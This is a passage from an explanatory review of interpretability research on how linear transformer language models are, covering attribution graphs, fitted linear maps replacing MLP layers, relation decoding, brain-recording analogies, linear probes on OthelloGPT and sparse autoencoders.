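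Normalisation was another suspected source of error in attribution patching's estimates. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, had called normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". In 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this by removing the normalisation layers from the language model GPT-2 Small, with further training to compensate, and comparing estimated with measured effects. The estimates were no more accurate than before. Removing one nonlinear step evidently need not make a network respond more linearly, because other nonlinear steps remain.

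### Contributions to the residual stream

A transformer's architecture allows a simpler way to attribute its output to individual blocks. Each block adds a vector to the residual stream, and the scores for the next word are a linear function of the normalised final activation. If the last normalisation is held fixed, one can calculate exactly how much each block's vector adds to each word's score.

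The sum is exact, but, as Hewitt observed, each block's output depends on the blocks before it. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and the first block adds 2. If the second block adds max(h − 2, 0), where h is the stream it receives, it adds 1 and the total is 4. Without the first block, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 1. Removing the first block therefore lowers the total by 3, even though that block added only 2.

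Now let the second block add max(3 − h, 0) instead. With the first block in place, it adds 0 and the total is 3. Without the first block, it adds 2 and the total is still 3. The first block's contribution is again 2, yet removing it has no effect on the total. A list of contributions therefore accounts for the total accurately but can mislead anyone who reads it as a list of causes. Hewitt makes a similar point about the logit lens. Treating the words it gives for a middle layer as what the model is about to output requires a linear relation between that layer and the last, which the architecture does not provide.

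### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs combine frozen gates with lists of contributions, and test the result with experiments. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, made up of millions of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The features are trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active at a time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or numbers that end in 6.

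The replacement is imperfect. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had about 88 features active per token and an average reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 235 features and 21.7 per cent. When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original's on half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts on which the original model's prediction was wrong or had a very high probability.

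For a single prompt, the researchers then build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention proportions and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original model, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output. All the activations and outputs now match exactly. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens and from the error terms:

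contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.

As with Golden's matrices, the match is exact by construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation and acknowledge that it does not guarantee the same mechanism. The choice of replacement also affects the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features that each write to a single layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, one activating the next. Features that write to several layers reduced the chain to its first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model reinforces the idea step by step.

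The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 disturbed the last-digit path but left the others mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92, so the tests supported the separation into paths better than the detailed arithmetic.

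Broader tests gave similar results. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. The researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same changes in it and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, and the predicted sizes of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Because the errors compound, these graphs are much better evidence for a model's next few steps than for a long chain of them.

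The interventions on individual features also kept attention fixed, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing which tokens the model attends to. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that swapping a whole internal state kept 90 per cent of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. But for some prompts, attention is the entire explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph also leaves out how the model identified the correct option.

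Error terms hide other steps in the model's computation. When someone wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so nobody could trace the model's refusal to its source.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. A follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down the attention computations that the original graphs had held fixed. The company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, also found interesting structure with the method, but saw hints that different kinds of replacement model break the same computation down differently. In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

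## Replacing whole layers with fitted linear maps

Because Golden's matrices changed with every sentence, they could reproduce a language model's output exactly. A fitted linear map stays the same for all inputs. Researchers record a layer's inputs and outputs for thousands of tokens, find the linear or affine map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs, and measure how closely it approximates the layer. Because a fitted map can fit poorly, a good fit is better evidence about a network than an exact reconstruction of its output for a single input.

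### A linearity score of 0.99

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted linear maps between the activations of successive layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other text-generating transformers. Let X be a table with one row per token, holding the activations at one layer, and let Y be the same table for the next layer. They subtract the average row from each table and divide each table by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives X̃ and Ỹ, and

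linearity score = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices A. Since Ỹ has size 1, the score is the share of the variation in the next layer's activations that the best linear map accounts for. It is an R² pooled over all coordinates. The scores were close to 1 in every model tested, and the paper sums them up as 0.99.

The residual stream can produce such a score by itself. A transformer layer adds its output to the stream, so if that output is small, simply copying X already predicts most of Y. Suppose the output is one tenth the length of the stream and wholly unpredictable from it. If the stream has variance 1, the output has variance 0.01 and the next stream has variance 1.01. The best map misses only the 0.01, so the score is

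1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem. They found that the blocks' outputs are short compared with the stream, and that subtracting the previous layer's activations before fitting lowers the score significantly. In the example, it would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.

The ordinary score therefore depends heavily on how much a layer changes the stream, so changes in the score during training are hard to interpret. The average score fell during pretraining in all the models with published checkpoints. The layers may have become more nonlinear, but their outputs may also have grown. In the example, doubling the output's length lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.96, although the output is just as predictable as before.

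For fine-tuning, the paper reports the score without the residual part, which rose for all seven models on all four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.38. The pretraining results use a different score, so the two sets of results do not show that fine-tuning reverses a trend from pretraining.

Another experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues suggests that the two scores can move in opposite directions. They trained small models with a penalty that pushed the activations of neighbouring layers towards the same direction, which should make each layer easier to predict from the one before. But the score without the residual part fell, and the larger model's average result on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suspect that the model compensated with more nonlinear processing.

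### Fitting the MLP block alone

A stricter test is to predict only what the MLP block adds, leaving out the residual stream. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, did this for Google's 2018 language model BERT, using almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings. The best linear map left between 30 and 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. This suggested to them that BERT makes active use of its nonlinearity.

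These figures depend on the inputs as well as the block, as does the line fitted to max(s, 0). In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived an exact formula for the best linear fit to an MLP with normally distributed inputs. For such inputs, the slope of the best line through an activation function is the function's average derivative. For a ReLU, this is the share of inputs that are positive. The table applies the formula to a single ReLU whose inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

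| Average input | Inputs that open the gate | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.09 |

Belrose and Rigg used their method to track a small classifier of handwritten digits during training. The share of variance that the linear fit missed fell for the first few hundred steps. It then began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. A quadratic fit stayed about equally good over the same period. This classifier has no residual stream, so growing block outputs cannot explain its loss of linearity.

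They also tested whether the classifier uses the directions to which the linear fit responds most strongly, by removing those directions from the test images. Removing four cut the classifier's accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing all ten left it near chance, although people could still read the digits. The classifier therefore depends on these directions, even though the linear fit doesn't describe everything the classifier computes.

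### Replacing MLP blocks in working models

R² weights all variation in a block's output equally, even variation that hardly affects the model's predictions. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured how the predictions change when an affine map replaces the MLP block in one layer at a time. Balogh fitted each map to the block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), then ran the model with the replacement on other text.

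The damage from replacing a layer is measured by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text less well. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise of 1 per cent means the average loss is about 0.01 higher. The six models were two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open research models.

| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
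|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

The figures cover every layer of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, all but the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, and five or six layers of each smaller Pythia model. The two families differ widely. Replacing any MLP block in GPT-2 Large with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, but replacing the first one in Pythia-2.8B multiplies it by six. Balogh suspects that the order of operations is responsible. In GPT-2, the MLP block receives the result of attention, while in Pythia the MLP block and attention process the same input in parallel, so Pythia's MLP blocks may have to do more of the computation. This is plausible, but the families also differ in how they encode word positions,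 and the experiment does not separate these causes.

The small effect on GPT-2's predictions need not conflict with the BERT result. The models are different, and the two measurements could disagree even within one model, because most of the residual stream passes around an MLP block unchanged and later layers may not use the part of the output that the linear map misses. For the same reason, a small effect does not prove that the map reproduces the block's function. The model might predict nearly as well with the block removed, and Balogh did not compare the maps with removal. Razzhigaev and colleagues made a similar comparison with whole layers. Removing the most linear layers damaged predictions more than replacing them with linear maps trained to imitate the originals, so the maps did contribute something.

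Replacing many blocks together raises perplexity far more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of the blocks in layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by at most 2.5 per cent. If these increases compounded, replacing twelve of the blocks would raise it by at most 34 per cent. When Balogh replaced twelve at once, perplexity rose by 246 per cent. The small effect of a single replacement therefore depends partly on the other layers being intact. One likely reason is that replacing earlier blocks changes the inputs to later ones, so the later maps receive inputs that differ from those they were fitted on.

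### Predicting where nonlinearity matters

Balogh also tried to keep the nonlinear block only where it was needed. For each token position, Balogh measured the change in loss when the linear map replaced the original block. A small classifier, called a gate, was trained to identify the positions where this change was at or below the median. The gate then sent each activation either to the linear map or to the block. The simplest gate has one weight per coordinate of the activation and one constant, and larger gates gave no consistent improvement in GPT-2 Medium.

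In GPT-2, these gates sent between 25 and 56 per cent of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 per cent. But they were poor classifiers, ranking one position of each kind correctly only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Good routing was hardly necessary, since replacing most blocks in GPT-2 Medium at every position raised perplexity only slightly. If replacing a block everywhere raises perplexity by 2.5 per cent, replacing it at a random 40 per cent of positions should raise it by about 1 per cent.

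At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model predicted text better than the original, by at most 0.1 per cent. Balogh interprets this as a sign that the original blocks overfit, but each layer's result is for the best of four gate designs, so gains this small could be luck.

The gates' decisions correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the" or "of", but further tests did not support a simple rule based on the token. At the three layers examined, thirteen token properties, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variance in δ. Balogh also listed 221 tokens that, on average, needed the nonlinear block at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that could be checked in other articles, only 47 still needed it, and 40 did better with the linear map. The correlation was 0.04 between the two sets of articles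 and −0.06 between Wikipedia and fiction.

Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. A gate that received only the context, meaning what earlier layers had added to the token's initial vector, did about as well as one that received the whole activation. But a gate that received only the initial vector was nearly as good as the context-only gate at layer 12, ranking 56.8 per cent of pairs correctly against 57.5 per cent. It was clearly worse only at the last layer, with 56.7 against 60.5 per cent. The experiments are good evidence that no fixed list of tokens will predict when the nonlinear block is needed, but they do not show what in the context makes it necessary.

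### Low average cost and rare inputs

The increase in loss, δ, varies widely between positions. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003, but one position in twenty has a δ of 0.45 or more. At those positions, the linear map cuts the probability of the correct next token by more than a third. They alone add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, or about 2.3 per cent to perplexity, which is roughly the whole increase from replacing a middle layer. At the remaining positions, the increases and decreases in loss are mostly small or cancel out.

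The single ReLU with an average input of −2 shows how this can happen. It outputs 0 for 97.7 per cent of its inputs, so the best line stays close to 0 and its typical error is only 0.07. But when the input is 1, the neuron outputs 1 and the line gives 0.08. If the neuron's purpose is to detect something rare, the line has a low average error but reproduces almost none of the neuron's response to it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that a few tokens had very large errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B, and they suggest that rare, strongly nonlinear features greatly affect the model's behaviour.

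A linear model can match most of a network's output and still miss the part that makes the network more accurate than linear regression. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained small networks on tabular data and then fitted linear models to their outputs. For medical insurance costs, the linear copy matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.867 and the copy had 0.784, the same as an ordinary linear regression fitted without the network. The network's advantage over linear regression therefore came entirely from the 8 per cent of its output variation that the copy missed.

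If a network predicts about as well as the data allow, the best linear approximation to its outputs is also nearly the best linear approximation to the data. A linear map that closely approximates the network may therefore show only that the task is mostly linear.

If replacing a layer with a linear map lowers performance only slightly on average, the map is worth using when only the average matters, for instance to save computing time. But the small average drop is weak evidence that the layer computes linearly or that the map works well on rare inputs.

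### Further training with linear layers

Models can adapt to linear layers with more training. Balogh replaced the MLP blocks in four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text rose from 22.98 to 27.09 after the replacement, then fell to 20.64 after the training, 10.2 per cent below the original.

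Balogh concludes that the original blocks were "actively harmful", but a control experiment does not support this. Fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8 per cent, more than the 13.5 per cent that the linear version reached with longer training. The only version to beat the control kept the four nonlinear blocks alongside the linear maps and used trained gates to mix their outputs, which lowered perplexity by 17.3 per cent. This suggests that adding a linear path can help, but it doesn't show that removing the nonlinear blocks does.

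The linear maps also worked less well on unfamiliar text. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, inserting the four maps raised perplexity by 36.7 per cent before any further training, about twice the rise on Wikipedia text. After training, perplexity on LAMBADA was 38.6 per cent above the original. Nearly all of that increase was present before training, although Balogh attributes it to training on Wikipedia. The maps were fitted to Wikipedia text and evidently fit fiction less well.

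### From a subject to its answer

A linear map can sometimes replace many layers at once if the task is narrow. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models complete sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the". By the middle layers, the activation at "Davis", called s, already contains facts about the musician. The later layers turn it into the final activation o, which gives "trumpet". For many relations, this step is approximately

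o ≈ βWs + b,

with the same W, b and β for every subject.

Hernandez and colleagues obtained W by averaging the Jacobian of o with respect to s over eight examples of a relation, not by training it to predict answers. The constant b is the average of o − Ws over the same examples. The factor β is needed because W underestimates how much o changes with s. For four relations they checked, switching from one subject to another changed the output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They used β = 2.25 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

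They link the shallow slope to normalisation, which removes changes in the size of s. In any case, an exactly affine function would need no such factor, because its Jacobian gives the right change over any distance. The real function must be steeper between subjects than at them. The map can therefore predict the right answer without describing how the output changes between subjects.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" applies two tests to the map, using only facts that the model gets right. Faithfulness is how often the map and the model give the same next token. Causality is how often an edit based on the map changes the model's answer as intended. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", for example, the researchers subtract the final activation for "trumpet" from the one for "guitar". They multiply the difference by an approximate inverse of the map's matrix W to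 get a change in the subject's activation s, then add that change to the activation at "Davis".

Across 47 relations in GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59, or 0.43 without the correction for slope, and causality averaged 0.81. Edits may succeed more often than predictions because they need only push s far enough in roughly the right direction. The settings also favoured the edits, because a search chose the layer and the form of the inverse for each relation to make them work well.

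The maps fit some relations much better than others:

- Faithfulness was about 0.93 for the superlatives of adjectives, 0.85 for capital cities and 0.8 for the sports that athletes play.
- For people's occupations it was between 0.41 and 0.46.
- For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 0.06, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies.

The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

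Even when the map fits well, it covers only part of the computation. The method worked much less well when applied to the subject's initial vector instead of its middle-layer activation. The early layers have to gather the facts about the subject, and the map's good fit is not evidence that they do so linearly.

The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. The researchers repeated a falsehood in each prompt, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", so that GPT-J would continue it. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on only 2 per cent of these prompts. Applying the map to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first on 54 per cent.

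### Linear relations and training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a relation is more likely to have a good linear map if its subjects and answers often appear together in the training data. They studied 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public. In the OLMo models, the average number of joint appearances for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of answers alone.

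Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. The researchers could test earlier versions of the OLMo models, and found that this held even early in training if the pairs were common enough. Relations that a model recalls accurately are usually also linear, but the relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but causality was only 0.44. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Models can evidently recall rare facts in some other way, which Merullo and colleagues say is still unclear.

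The study did not change the training data, so the correlation may have other causes. For example, relations with common pairs may also have fewer possible answers, which is the explanation Hernandez and colleagues gave. Training otherwise identical models on data with different pair frequencies would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the number of answers.

The maps may also be less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps were right more than 70 per cent of the time on a relation they were not made for. For instance, the maps for the genders associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics overlapped. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives,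 probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

Christ and colleagues also compressed all 47 maps together, from 788 million numbers to fewer than a million, and the result was more accurate than maps compressed separately. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country that a city or a dish is connected with. This fits the idea that early layers gather facts and a linear step reads them out. However, they trained their maps on the correct answers instead of taking them from the model's Jacobian, so the maps may extract properties that the model does not use in this way.

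### Linear models of brain recordings

Neuroscience has a similar puzzle, in that individual neurons respond nonlinearly but linear models predict recordings of the whole brain well. *Is the brain macroscopically linear?* (Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues, 2020) compared linear and nonlinear models on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 700 people at rest and on recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 people. Each model predicted the next measurement from earlier ones. The nonlinear models included deep neural networks and equations for the activity of groups of neurons. Linear models predicted best and left the least structure in their errors.

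This does not rule out a better nonlinear model. But when Nozari and colleagues predicted one brain region's scan signal from that of a single other region, they could estimate the best possible predictor of any kind, and it did no better than a straight line.

The comparison also included a "zero model", which predicts that nothing will change. On the electrode recordings, where measurements were taken in quick succession, its median R² was above 0.97. A deep neural network also scored above 0.97, which would look impressive without that baseline. Copying the last measurement raises R² here, just as copying the residual stream raises the linearity score.

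Nozari and colleagues used simulations to show four ways in which nonlinear neurons can produce signals that look linear:

- **Averaging over space.** Each recording combines the activity of very many neurons. In the simulation, each unit turned its input x into tanh(x), an S-shaped curve. With only about five independent units, the average output was already close to a linear function of the average input. Averages of many independent quantities approach a joint normal distribution, in which the best prediction of one quantity from another is a straight line. If all the units received the same input, the average would keep the S shape, so this works only when neurons are not all closely synchronised.
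- **Averaging over time.** An fMRI signal follows changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity and smooth it out. Combining successive moments has much the same effect as combining neurons.
- **Noise.** Measurement errors blur a curve. In the simulation, noise as strong as the signal hid the nonlinearity completely.
- **Scarce data.** With about 1,000 time points, their best nonlinear method could not beat a linear model once there were about 40 input signals. A grid with just two points for each of 40 signals would already need about a trillion measurements.

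Averaging can make the relation between recorded signals linear, whereas noise and scarce data only make a nonlinear relation harder to detect. In either case, the neurons themselves may be nonlinear. *Linear-Threshold Network Models for Describing and Analyzing Brain Dynamics* (McCreesh, Nozari and Cortés, 2024) uses nonlinear models of neuron populations to describe seizures and memory. Unlike linear systems, these models can have several separate stable states.

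Measurement noise and scarce data matter much less for artificial networks, because researchers can record activations almost exactly and in any quantity. Averaging looks more relevant, and Balogh suggests that small nonlinear effects cancel out across the thousands of neurons in an MLP block. But averaging makes brain signals linear because the recordings show only the average input, whereas a linear fit to an MLP block uses the whole input vector. For a layer of ReLUs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, both centred on zero, the best linear fit accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance in the output, however many ReLUs the layer has. Cancellation across neurons therefore cannot fully explain why replacing some trained MLP blocks with linear maps degrades the model so little.

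## Reading concepts from activations with linear probes

A linear probe is a linear map that uses the activation at one layer to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable or which player owns a piece on a game board. Much of the evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from probes, but probes can also find properties that the network never uses.

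### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe, researchers run the network on thousands of inputs for which they know the answer and record the activation h at a chosen layer. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes w·h + b and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. Training adjusts only w and b, while the network's weights stay fixed. If there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes one such score for each and predicts the one with the highest score.

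Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs, because a probe has so many weights. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,097 adjustable constants, enough to fit any labels on 4,097 typical examples.

High accuracy on new inputs shows that a flat boundary in activation space separates the two cases, at that layer and for that kind of input. A linear probe measures how accessible information is to a linear function, so low accuracy does not show that the information is missing. For example, the text of a review determines whether it is favourable, but no weighted sum of the letters would reveal this.

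In 2021 Jennifer White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones. But a powerful probe may learn to solve the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the network, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes. In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn in this way.

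### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors which a small language model assigned to words obeyed approximate equations such as

king − queen ≈ man − woman.

An analogy test completes "a is to b as c is to ?" by computing b − a + c from the words' vectors and picking the word with the closest vector. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75 per cent on one such test but under 30 per cent on a larger test with more kinds of relation.

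In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic put forward the general claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. By Lee and colleagues' count, only five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of that year, in any field. By December 2025 there were 612. Many of these papers don't test the hypothesis and only cite it to justify linear tools. It has several versions:

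- The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions.
- The weak version holds that they represent some features this way.
- A causal version, which Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one concept. It holds that the differences between such pairs share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

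A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not among the "some". The causal version is more precise, but it does not easily cover concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of how much a probe's result depends on the choice of feature comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs turns them over. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board, to predict which moves are legal next.

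*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used probes that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the accuracy at the worst and best layers.

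| Probe | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8 per cent, and linear probes on an untrained network score at most 37 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and reported that the linear probe worked even on a single-layer model.

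The failure of the colour probes is an instance of the exclusive-or problem. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and p are equal, and no affine function of m and p can compute whether they are equal. If the activations represent m and p as directions, a linear probe can find the empty squares but not the colours of the discs. About half the squares are filled on average over a whole game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75 per cent, which matches the best result.

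The 2022 measurements were correct, but they did not show that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. But researchers who are free to redefine a feature until a linear probe succeeds will also find linearity more often. In this case, though, the new definition is simple and suits a game whose rules treat both players alike. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changed the model's moves as predicted.

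### Claims that an experiment can refute

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerance for error. For example, one could claim that a linear probe on the fourth layer of OthelloGPT identifies whether a square is mine, yours or empty at least 98 per cent of the time on randomly generated games. An experiment can refute this claim, and a failure with another model or feature would be irrelevant to it.

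A network has formed a representation of a feature if a linear function can read the feature from the network's activations. The network uses that representation if changing it changes the output as a change in the feature should. Probes test only whether the representation has formed, not whether the network uses it.

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes could first read the whole board correctly from OthelloGPT's activations with the layer where the model's own output step first gave all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, which would not be expected if the model always worked out the whole board and then derived the moves from it. Changing the board representation still changed the moves late in the game, so the model probably has several ways to find legal moves, only some of which depend on the full board.

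### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to choose a feature and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of directions from unlabelled activations. It computes

f = ReLU(Eh), ĥ = Df = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where E and D are matrices and the dᵢ are the columns of D. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the number of nonzero fᵢ. Usually m is much larger than the number of neurons. The result is a dictionary that describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. The second step is exactly linear, and the ReLU in the first only decides which features are active. Many of the directions respond to something recognisable, such as words beginning with "w".

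The reconstruction is never perfect. The remainder, h − ĥ, may contain noise, features too rare for the dictionary to learn, or structure that is not a sparse sum of directions, and its size does not show which of these it contains. It can also contain what a researcher is looking for, as happened with the scrambled request for malware in the attribution graph.

### Storing a feature and reading it

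A dictionary of this kind depends on two easily confused properties. Garg and colleagues call a set of features linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover each feature's value.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores the features "cat" and "happy" along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not perpendicular, so the activation for a happy text without a cat still has a first coordinate of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) separates the two features, giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Adding "cat" to an activation, however, means adding (1, 0), which points 37° away from the probe. The best direction for reading a feature is therefore not generally the best direction for writing it.

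If the same two neurons store three features along directions 120° apart, and only one feature is active at a time, with any value between −1 and 1, then the activation lies on one of three lines. A decoder that first identifies the line can recover the value exactly, but any set of linear probes for the three features will give a reading that is wrong by at least a third on some activations.

This helps explain why linear decoding needs more neurons than nonlinear decoding in the capacity result of Garg and colleagues described earlier. Adding a threshold to the linear decoder hardly reduces the number needed. With either kind of decoder, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once. The difference between decoders also matters inside the network, because each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum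 of its inputs.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A feature may be a displacement between activations, a probe that reads them, one term in a sum, or a subspace of several dimensions, and these are different mathematical objects. If we describe the same activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Software lets researchers compare v and w directly because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

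A plain sum of concepts also loses word order. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts and so have the same sum. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that networks combine each word with its role by multiplication. If f is the vector for "actor" and r the vector for "subject", the combination frᵀ contains the product of every entry of f with every entry of r. They model the activation as a linear function of the sum of these combinations. For simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, this formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60 per cent in three language models.

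The formula also explains why analogies work. When two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one's activation from the other's cancels everything else, so the resulting vector is the same whatever the verb and object are. Zhang and McCoy used their fitted formula to construct analogies, probes and sparse autoencoders that performed about as well as the standard versions. So several linear methods can succeed on a representation that depends on multiplication.

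### The days of the week

The strong version of the hypothesis fails for some features if "direction" means a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions. They excluded features that split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. They found candidates by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. In GPT-2, one group held the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle, and others held the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

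A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a circle into what look like unrelated features, one for each day. A few directions spanning the circle's plane could describe every day, but several would have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty favours a separate direction for each day because then only one needs to be active.

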